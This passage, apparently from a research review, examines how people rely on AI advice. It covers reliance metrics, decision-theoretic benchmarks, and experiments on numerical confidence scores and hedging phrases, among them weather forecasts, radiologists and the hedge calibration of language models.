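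|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, and the low RAIR as a sign of severe underreliance. Both readings seem doubtful for the first group. Its RAIR and RSR add up to 101.5%, so people switched to wrong advice (28%) almost as often as to right advice (30%). The AI was right on half of the reviews and people alone were right on slightly more, so anyone who couldn't tell its good advice from its bad would have done best never to switch. With the highlighted words, the sum rises to 108%. This may be a real improvement, but the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

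The two rates can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that only highlighted features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. One would expect both results if the examples mostly made people switch to the AI's answer more often.

A single score for "appropriate reliance" hides this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise their score by following its advice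 slightly more often, regardless of whether the advice is right.

### Why outcomes are a poor way to grade reliance

All of these scores are based on how each decision turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, count accepting a wrong answer as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that people can't know how a decision will be graded when they make it. They imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same AI recommendation. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so relying on the AI was "appropriate" for one application and "inappropriate" for the other, although no loan officer could have told them apart.

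Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which means following the AI when it is expected to do better than the human. That expectation depends on what the human could have known. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also calls for a definition of appropriate reliance that allows for the limited information people have when they decide.

Outcome grading can even lead researchers to choose the wrong remedy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that people with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. Yet researchers who grade the same decisions by outcome find that most errors come from accepting wrong advice, and so diagnose overreliance.

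To see how both can be true, suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. People reject 12 of its right answers and accept 18 of its 20 wrong ones, so they end up with 70 right. Measured by outcome, overreliance is the bigger problem, causing 18 errors compared with 12 from underreliance. But these people would have got 80 right by accepting every answer, and making them more suspicious of the AI could easily make their decisions worse.

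Outcome grading also treats all errors alike, although a wrong choice between two almost equally likely answers costs very little on average.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo and colleagues replace outcome grading with a comparison to an ideal decision maker. They treat the user's own answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, and her decision as a choice between them. Her reliance level is how often she chooses the AI's when the two differ:

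γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer).

This is the switching rate again, but now it has a standard to meet. Four average payoffs per case supply the standard:

- The rational baseline, R₀, is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI and always keeping one's own answer.
- The rational benchmark, R, is what an ideal decision maker would earn. She sees the case and both answers, knows how they relate to the truth, and picks the answer with the higher expected payoff each time.
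- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is what the ideal decision maker would earn if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did, but could still choose the best cases in which to do it.
- B is what the real user earned.

The appropriate reliance level is the ideal decision maker's own. A user who follows the AI more often than that overrelies, and one who follows it less often underrelies. The cost of her mistakes then splits into two parts, each measured as a share of what a person could gain by combining the two recommendations perfectly:

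reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. If the two losses add up to less than 1, the user did better with the AI than either would have done alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

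Take 100 yes-or-no questions on which a user and an AI disagree. The AI is right in 60 and the user in 40, and each right answer earns a point. Suppose too that a sufficiently careful person could tell from each question who is right. Then R is 100, R₀ is 60 and the appropriate reliance level is 60%. Four users might do as follows:

| User | Follows the AI | Right answers | RAIR | RSR | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
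|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it in a random 60 cases | 60% | 52 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 1.2 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 60 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Follows it in 50 of the right cases and 20 of the wrong ones | 70% | 70 | 83% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Follows it in the right 60 cases | 60% | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first user gets 36 answers right by following the AI (60% of 60) and 16 on her own (40% of 40), for a total of 52. Her reliance level is ideal, but she does worse than someone who follows the AI blindly, and all of her loss is discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the AI more or less would not address the cause.

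But suppose nobody could have told whether the first user or the AI was right. The ideal decision maker would then always follow the AI, because it is right more often, and get 60 right answers. The appropriate reliance level would be 100%, and the first user would be underrelying, with 8 fewer right answers as a result. (The two ratios are undefined here because R equals R₀, so one has to look at the payoffs directly.) Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the judgment of it changes because it depends on what she could have known.

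Stated confidence matters because it can help her tell when to follow the AI. Suppose the AI attaches a confidence to each answer, and in these disagreements it is right in 80% of the 50 high-confidence cases and 40% of the 50 low-confidence ones. With nothing else to go on, she should follow it in the first group and keep her own answers in the second, which gets her 40 + 30 = 70 right answers. That is 10 more than she would get by always following the AI. Her decisions are the best possible with that information, but her RAIR is only 67% and her RSR 75%. Grading by outcome would count 10 cases of overreliance and 20 of underreliance.

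### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three earlier experiments, and in each they found something that the original measures had missed.

Lai and Tan had people judge hotel reviews, as Schemmer and colleagues later did, and measured trust by how often people accepted the AI's verdicts. The AI was much better at the task than the participants. In all five conditions that included its verdict, people did worse than if they had always followed it. Even the mis-reliant benchmark was lower than the AI's own score, so people followed the AI too seldom to match it, however well they chose when to follow it. But the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's score, because the participants had very little information that the AI lacked. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and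 AI can do better together.

Reliance loss was similar whether people saw a heatmap of influential words or a statement of the AI's accuracy, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. This is a little surprising, since one accuracy figure for all reviews doesn't show which ones are doubtful. Perhaps the figure helped people decide how sure they had to be before overruling the AI.

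Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. The reanalysis covers the part of their experiment that used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because the explanations encouraged overreliance.

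The reanalysis confirms that people overrelied in every condition, but the reliance loss was very small. Most of the total loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that either. If this is correct, warning people to trust the AI less would have helped them little, and they needed a better way to tell which of its answers to doubt.

In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others made their own first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, the people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Recording a first answer may therefore change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The finding needs confirmation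 because an appendix that repeats the analysis with another method describes the opposite effect on reliance loss.

Participants gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and they scored higher on the probabilities. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which gives 0.75 points for answering 50%, whatever happens, and only 0 or 1 for a yes or no. A fairer comparison is with people's performance before they saw advice. With advice, their probabilities scored higher than before, but their yes-or-no predictions scored about the same. Better beliefs apparently didn't lead to better decisions, so a study that asks only how likely an answer is to be right could overstate how much users benefit.

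### What a test of action-based calibration has to record

To call a decision a mistake, researchers need to show that the participant could have made a better one with the information she had. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI advice published between 2018 and 2021, of which 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one experimental condition, and only 7 did so in every condition.

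Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly paid participants according to the same scoring used to judge their answers, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee. Participants paid a flat fee have no particular reason to share the researchers' view of which errors are serious.

For action-based calibration, a test needs at least five records for each answer or participant:

- The stated confidence exactly as the user saw it, whether that was a number, a hedging phrase or nothing.
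- Whether the answer was right, so that researchers can work out the accuracy at each level of confidence on the questions actually used. Accuracy elsewhere won't do, as the hotel reviews show, where an AI with 86% accuracy was right half the time.
- The decision itself, meaning whether the user acted on the answer, checked it or held back.
- The payoffs of each decision, which set her threshold. She has to know them too.
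- What she knew beforehand, including her own answer, how sure she was of it, and what she had learned about the AI from instructions or feedback.

The user's own answer belongs on the list because disagreement is evidence that the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a user is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right about 73% of the time. A user with a threshold of 75% should therefore act on the AI's answer if she has no opinion, but not if she disagrees.

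Payoffs should include effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who can either accept the AI's answer or work out her own at some cost. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L and the effort costs her e, accepting pays whenever

P(AI right) > P(she would be right) − e / (G + L).

A participant who wants to save effort may sensibly accept an answer from an AI that is less accurate than she is. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer, with no penalty for a wrong one. If a participant would give up 3 cents to avoid working out an answer herself, she could reasonably defer to an AI up to 25 percentage points less accurate. She would look careless in the experiment, but she might take great care over something with higher stakes, such as a tax return.

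It also helps to ask participants how likely they think the answer is to be right, and to reward their estimates with a proper scoring rule, because their estimates can show where a decision went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish several errors. A user may start with a mistaken idea of how often the AI is right, misread the display, combine the two badly, or form a sensible belief and then choose the wrong action. Suppose a user should claim a deduction only if the AI's answer is at least 75% likely to be right. A clearer display might help if she sees "60%" and reports a belief of 90%, but probably won't if she reports 60% and claims the deduction anyway.

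### Limits of the benchmarks

When every case is different, the rational benchmark has the same problem that calibration measures have with forecasts that never repeat. If the 100 disagreements concern 100 unique questions, and nobody could have told who was right, an evaluator who treats the sample as the whole population will set the benchmark at 100 instead of 60. She will then blame users for not knowing who was right.

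Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. The upper limit treats the sample as the truth, as above. For the lower limit, they sort similar cases into clusters, let the ideal decision maker see only which cluster a case belongs to, and test the resulting choices on held-out data. The true benchmark should lie between the two limits, which can be far apart. The main results use the upper limit, which can exaggerate discrimination loss. However, discrimination loss was still the main source of loss in the LSAT experiment when they used clusters.

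The framework also groups together some mistakes that have different causes. A person may follow the AI in the wrong cases because she misjudges its reliability or her own, and both count as discrimination loss. A remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other. Guo and colleagues also assume that people form their own view and consider the AI's, so the results mean little for participants who skip either step.

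Choosing between two ready-made answers is unlike much chatbot use. A user may take half of a suggested email, or notice from the model's reasoning that both answers were wrong and find a third. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that researchers have mostly tested the measures on tasks with a fixed right answer. The participants in 20 of its 22 studies were laypeople or crowd workers, and about half of the studies list the choice of participants, or a task with no real stakes for them, as a limitation.

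## Experiments with numerical confidence scores

In experiments, people follow advice more often when it comes with a higher confidence score, but they make better decisions in only some of these experiments. A percentage should be the easiest kind of stated confidence to act on, because users don't have to guess what it means as they do with "I think it might be". The other experiments show several ways that even a clear number can fail to help.

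### Salting roads

The clearest success is in weather forecasting. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) state their finding in their title, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, 304 psychology students each ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 120 winter days. Every day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and chose whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads or save the money and pay a $6,000 penalty if it froze. The cost-loss ratio is 1/6, so salting pays whenever the chance of freezing is 17% or more. Participants earned $1 in real money for every $1,000 they finished with above what salting every night would have left them.

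One group saw only the temperature. The second also saw the probability of freezing, and the third saw the same probability as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth saw no probability but received a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the 17% threshold. It froze about as often as the probabilities implied. For half the days, LeClerc doubled the forecast error without changing the forecast temperatures.

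The table shows how much worse each group's decisions were than the best possible ones. LeClerc calculated the losses from the probability of freezing on each night, so luck doesn't affect them.

| Forecast | Average loss per day, small forecast errors | Average loss per day, large forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 |
| Temperature and probability | $91 | $355 |
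| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 |

The numbers reduced the loss by about a third, even though the group without them already had most of the same information. Within each half of the experiment, the forecast temperature had a correlation of about −0.9 with the probability of freezing, but people apparently couldn't convert one into the other very well.

When the forecast errors doubled, a given forecast temperature came with a higher risk of frost. On nights when salting was worth the cost, people who were given probabilities correctly salted more often (72% of the time, up from 64%). People who weren't given them salted slightly less often (58%, down from 63%), perhaps because they had lost faith in the forecasts.

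These results come only from the 150 participants who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the less accurate ones first, the type of forecast made no significant difference. If that holds elsewhere, seeing poor forecasts first can remove the benefit of including probabilities.

The computer's advice helped surprisingly little, since anyone who followed it would have made the best decision every time. Explaining the arithmetic behind it didn't help much either. In another of LeClerc's experiments, people who received both advice and a probability did better than people who saw only the temperature, with an average expected cost of $1,034 a day instead of $1,121. No group received the probability alone, so that experiment can't show what the advice added. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011) reported in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*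 that the advice added nothing.

### When the score doesn't change the best decision

The probability of freezing was above the road managers' threshold on some nights and below it on others, so knowing it could change what they decided. A confidence score that never crosses the user's threshold can't improve her decisions, however well she understands it.

In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), reported in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 72 online workers guessed whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age and occupation. They gave their own answer, then chose between it and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, which was well calibrated, in the form "correct *N* times out of 10". The researchers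 drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so cases with low AI confidence were common.

When participants didn't see the AI's confidence score, they switched to its answer about equally often at every level of confidence. Showing the score made them switch much more often when the AI's confidence was above 80%, but made little difference below that. The same thing happened when participants had to decide, before seeing the AI's answer, whether to hand it the question. The score influenced people in the right direction, but their final answers were no more accurate.

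The AI was right on 75% of these cases and people on 65%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When two answers to a yes-or-no question differ, exactly one is right, so the AI must also have been right in most of the disagreements at every level. A participant with no special insight into a case therefore did best to switch to the AI's answer whenever it differed from her own, even when the AI's confidence was 55%. A low score correctly indicated that the AI might well be wrong, but her own answer was even more likely to be wrong.

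Zhang and colleagues give much the same explanation: the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. They had tried to avoid this by giving some participants a fact the AI lacked, the person's marital status, but it made no significant difference. Each of the eight conditions had only nine participants, so the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

### Radiologists and the Bayesian benchmark

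Radiologists often know things the AI doesn't, such as why the patient came to the hospital. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probability for each possible condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. For each condition, they gave their own probability and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers graded the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

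The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with theirs would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates were no more accurate. The clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

The average conceals two opposite effects. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability was somewhere in the middle. A person who used all her information correctly could never do worse, on average, by learning more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian, who combines her own reading with the AI's prediction according to the laws of probability. They described each radiologist's final estimate by the equation

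log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

Her own odds are the ones she gave without the AI. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient didn't. The ideal Bayesian has b = d = 1. She also allows for what she already knows, so if the AI's prediction is based only on a shadow she has already seen, she doesn't count the shadow twice.

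The version that fitted best had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. They also treated the AI as an independent second opinion, although its output was based on the same X-ray. Counting the same evidence twice could explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because it can move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because moving only part of the way in the right direction still helps a little.

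Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, while the AI puts it at 30%. A Bayesian who believed the two readings were independent would treat the AI's 30% as strong evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate, and would raise the estimate from 40% to 72%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the radiologist would raise hers to about 50%. But if the AI was reacting to the same shadow, its prediction adds very little new information and, if anything, suggests that her 40% was too high.

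When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average when they saw it than when they didn't, whereas the ideal Bayesian would have given lower ones.

The benchmark is demanding. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the data how often patients had a condition at each combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own, but the radiologists had only a description of the AI, figures on its performance and 50 example cases. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned sensibly from a mistaken idea of what information the AI's predictions reflected. Either way, calibration across all patients wouldn't have been enough, which is the problem that human-aligned calibration is meant to solve.

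Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve decisions by displaying a probability, though 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) varied only the AI's stated confidence. Participants guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Within each group, its confidence varied by up to 15 points from one photograph to the next.

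In the first experiment, 126 people received no help in judging the AI's confidence. In the second, another 126 people learned at the start whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also saw the correct answers during ten practice tasks, and then the AI's accuracy on them. Participants in both experiments received no feedback during the 30 main tasks.

| AI's average confidence | Users informed? | Adopted the AI's answer | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
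|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Misuse means switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, and disuse means not switching to it when it was right. (The disuse figures look alarming mainly because the definition seems to include cases in which the person already had the right answer and had no need to switch. The differences between groups are more informative than the levels.)

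In the first experiment, overconfidence led to misuse and underconfidence led to disuse, and each lowered users' accuracy by about 5 points. Only 26% of users with the overconfident AI recognized it as overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized it as underconfident.

In the second experiment, about three quarters recognized the problem, but they did no better. Users of the overconfident AI accepted fewer of its wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. Users of the underconfident AI hardly changed their behaviour. Both groups also trusted the AI's predictions less than uninformed users did, although the predictions were just as accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people lost confidence in the AI as a whole once they knew its scores were wrong.

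The wording of the warning may partly explain why users followed the overconfident AI too little. It described an overconfident AI as one that might claim 90% confidence and be right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. A user who subtracted 20 points from the AI's scores would have estimated its average accuracy at 60% instead of 70%, and would reasonably have followed it too little. But the wording can't explain why users also followed the underconfident AI too little. The example in that warning had the same 20-point gap in the opposite direction, so taking it literally should have made them follow the AI too much.

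Li and colleagues also use "well-calibrated" in a weak sense, to mean only that the average confidence equals the average accuracy. An AI that gave 84% confidence to all its wrong answers and 64% to all its right ones would count as well-calibrated. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of scores that are too high or too low overall, but weaker evidence about the value of a score that separates good answers from bad.

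### An experiment in which exaggeration helped

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people gave more accurate answers when the displayed confidence was too high.

The researchers used four tasks: dating paintings (Art), recognizing cities (Cities), spotting sarcasm, and guessing incomes from census data. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. Participants moved a pointer along a scale from one answer to the other, where the middle meant they were unsure. They then saw the advice marked on the same scale and could move the pointer again. Confidence in right answers raised their pay, and confidence in wrong ones lowered it. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it was roughly calibrated across the four tasks combined, with an ECE of 0.074.

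The method has three steps:

1. Predict whether a person will change her answer at all, which Vodrahalli and colleagues call activation. In the first round of data, people changed their answers about half the time.
2. Predict how far she will move if she does, which they call integration. Each of these two predictions comes from a small neural network that takes into account the person's first answer, the advice, and details such as age and education.
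3. Find the distortion of the advice that gives the best final answers according to these two predictions.

The distortion works on log odds. If the advice has a confidence of p in its preferred answer, let A = log(p / (1 − p)). The displayed confidence is then

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β)),

where α and β are zero or more. With α = 1 and β = 0, nothing changes. A larger α exaggerates differences in confidence, and a larger β raises all the advice, including the weakest. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, 90% becomes 96%, and no advice ever appears with less than 73%. The recommended answer always stays the same. The best β turned out to be large, which suggests that people mostly ignored weak advice.

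Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 new American participants for each task and gave each person either the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration raised accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They repeated the experiment on two tasks, Art and Cities, with 50 people each in the United Kingdom, without refitting the distortion. Final accuracy there was 8.5 percentage points higher with exaggeration on Art, 1.7 points higher on Cities and 5.2 points higher overall. Across the American and British participants combined, the improvement was significant (p = 0.009).

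The individual figures are much less certain than the overall direction, because each version of each task had only about 25 people. In a further experiment on the paintings, accuracy before any advice ranged from 63% to 70% across groups of about the same size. Much of an 8.5-point difference in final accuracy could therefore be due to chance differences between the people in each group.

### Exaggeration or correction?

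Exaggeration itself may not be what helped. When Vodrahalli and colleagues collected the data for their predictions, they told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate. The later experiments apparently used the same procedure, but without a little random noise. The advice was in fact 78% accurate on sarcasm and incomes, but it was 90% accurate on Art and 87% on Cities, the tasks on which exaggeration helped most.

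A participant who believed the instructions therefore underestimated the advice by 10 points on Art and 7 on Cities. The displayed confidence probably did little to correct this. The average advice, counting wrong advice as negative, was about equally strong on all four tasks, so nothing on the screen would have shown her that the advice was best on Art. Raising the confidence on Art may only have offset the understatement in the instructions.

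Vodrahalli and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern, that people benefit more from a push towards advice when the advice is better. One could test between the two explanations by telling participants that the advice on paintings is 90% accurate and seeing whether exaggeration still helps.

The further experiment on paintings offers a clue. Besides the original and the exaggerated confidence, it included two displays that gave every piece of advice the same confidence, either 75% or about 97%. After an adjustment for people's first answers, accuracy rose by these amounts:

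| Displayed confidence | Gain in accuracy after advice |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.0 points |
| Exaggerated | 28.5 points |
| Always about 97% | 29.1 points |
| Always 75% | 26.5 points |

People did better with a constant score of 75% than with the roughly calibrated scores. The constant score understates the accuracy of the advice, which is right 90% of the time, and doesn't show which answers are doubtful. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people benefited because they stopped ignoring advice that the original display had marked as weak. When advice is right this often overall, even the weak advice is usually worth taking.

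That also makes the conflict with Li and colleagues less puzzling. In the first round of the painting task, people were right 64% of the time before any advice and about 76% with the original advice, still far below the 90% they would have scored by copying it. They were following it too little, so pushing them to follow it more helped. In Li and colleagues' experiment with city photographs, people were right about 65% of the time alone and roughly 77% with the well-calibrated AI, which was above the AI's own 70%. They were already choosing fairly well when to follow it, so pushing them to follow it more often could easily do harm.

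Exaggeration can therefore correct underreliance, but it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad, so their discrimination loss stays the same. It also has to fit the users, because a distortion that helps people who follow the advice too little will hurt those who already follow it enough.

The experiment also didn't test how long the benefit lasts. Participants never learned which answers were right, and Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that participants' behaviour would not change. People who could see that advice given with 96% confidence was wrong more than 4% of the time might begin to discount it. Experiments on repeated use could test this. It may also be unacceptable to mislead users, even for their own good. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead people and don't recommend it for practical use.

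### How steeply people respond to confidence

Ideally, a user with a fixed threshold would never act below it and always act above it, but real users respond much more gradually. In the first road-salting experiment, people who weren't given probabilities salted on 26% of the nights when the chance of freezing was below 17%, and on 70% of the nights when it was above. People who were given probabilities salted on 16% and 77% of those nights, which was closer to the ideal 0% and 100% but still far from it.

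Participants who described a threshold for salting also set it too high, on average at about 31% when they gave a percentage and 27 days in 100 when they gave a frequency. Only two of the 155 people shown probabilities or frequencies mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, people who saw it as a percentage left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for people who saw only the temperature. The people who saw percentages still did better overall because mistakes this close to the correct threshold cost little. At a 20% chance of freezing, not salting costs only $200 more on average than salting. The same percentages might have looked much less helpful if the penalty had been a death rather than a fine.

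A steep response can also be a bad sign. In the first experiment by Li and colleagues, raising the AI's average confidence from 60% to 80% raised adoption from 40% to 70%, or about 1.5 percentage points for every point of confidence. The AI's accuracy didn't change, so none of this increase was warranted. The radiologists, by contrast, gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved, but they were professionals who had already formed a view of the X-ray, while many of Li's participants were presumably guessing.

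As with the weight of advice, an average response doesn't show whether everyone moves part of the way or some people follow the advice fully and the rest ignore it. The first round of data from Vodrahalli and colleagues suggests that the second possibility is at least partly true, since people changed their answers only 35% of the time on sarcasm and 56% on cities. A higher number could bring everyone closer to the right estimate if they all move halfway. But if half already respond correctly, the same number will push them too far and help the others only if they stop ignoring it.

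## Experiments with hedging phrases

People act less often on an answer that comes with a hedge. This improves their decisions only if the hedges mostly accompany wrong answers, or if a hedge prompts them to look for better information. The main experiments tested these two possibilities separately, with encouraging but limited results. Unlike percentages, hedging phrases also require readers to work out what the words mean.

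### What the words mean to readers

In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people read statements containing 14 different expressions of uncertainty and gave a probability for each. Nobody could check the statements, so participants had to judge the words rather than the facts. On average, they gave higher probabilities to more confident expressions.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several decades of research on how people interpret hedging phrases into average probabilities for 115 phrases. People take "almost certain" to mean about 92%, "very likely" 85%, "likely" 66% and "I think" 63%.

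People differ around these averages, and the differences can change a decision. Suppose a model says that a tax deduction is "likely" to be valid, and two taxpayers will each claim it only if they think the chance is at least 75%. If one takes "likely" to mean 66% and the other takes it to mean 80%, both acceptable readings of the word, only the second will claim the deduction.

Steyvers and colleagues give some idea of how much readers differ. Their participants rated nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of confidence with three lengths. Two people's average ratings correlated at about 0.55 on multiple-choice questions and 0.34 on short-answer ones. Part of the disagreement is presumably noise, since each person saw only four or five explanations of each kind.

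Near-synonyms can also have quite different effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 52% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm pretty sure it's", compared with 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's".

### Whether models use the words consistently

If people take "very likely" to mean 85%, a model should use it for answers that are right about 85% of the time. Duan and colleagues checked this by finding the percentage for each phrase that best explained which of GPT-4o's answers to a set of science questions were right.

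| Phrase | People's average reading | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Sure | 83% | 84% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |

Going by ordinary meanings, a reader would trust "very likely" more than "I think", but GPT-4o was apparently right more often when it wrote "I think". The exact values deserve little weight. They run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, and GPT-4o can hardly have been wrong every time it wrote "likely", which suggests that the values were rescaled. If so, only their order is meaningful. They also come from the accuracy of GPT-4o's answers, so they don't show how GPT-4o itself would interpret the phrases.

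Even with fitted values, GPT-4o's wording only weakly predicted whether its answers were right. The AUC was 0.70 on the science questions and 0.57 on trivia. On school mathematics problems, the phrases' ordinary meanings predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.41.

A model that used hedging phrases oddly but consistently could still be useful, because a regular user could learn what it meant by them. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested for this consistency with seven models and seven sets of questions. They recorded how often each model was right when it used each phrase, and used those rates to predict its accuracy on other questions. The predictions had an average ECE of 8 points on new questions from the same set, but 18 points on questions from a different set. Asking the models for a percentage gave an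 ECE of 17 points.

Liu and colleagues also found that the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between sets of questions, with the correlation between two sets' rankings averaging only 0.21. A phrase's accuracy depended mostly on how difficult the questions were. Someone who learns that a model's "fairly certain" answers about geography are usually right therefore can't assume the same about tax law.

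Newer models seem at first to use hedging phrases more consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They compared each phrase with the model's internal confidence, estimated by asking the same question repeatedly. If 3 of 20 new responses contradict a sentence, the model's confidence in it is 85%. This measures how consistent the model's answers are rather than whether they are right, since a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times. For 11 of the 13 models, the correlation between phrase rankings on different sets was at least 0.68.

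But those rankings count the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When that category is removed, the correlation falls from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, whether they hedge is a more dependable signal than which hedge they use.

### Hedges that prompt people to check

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedging affects decisions. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up anything they liked. Three of the four groups also saw an AI's answers, taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on four and wrong on four.

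One group saw answers without hedges. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, one in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and the other in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with AI | Accuracy | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
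| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
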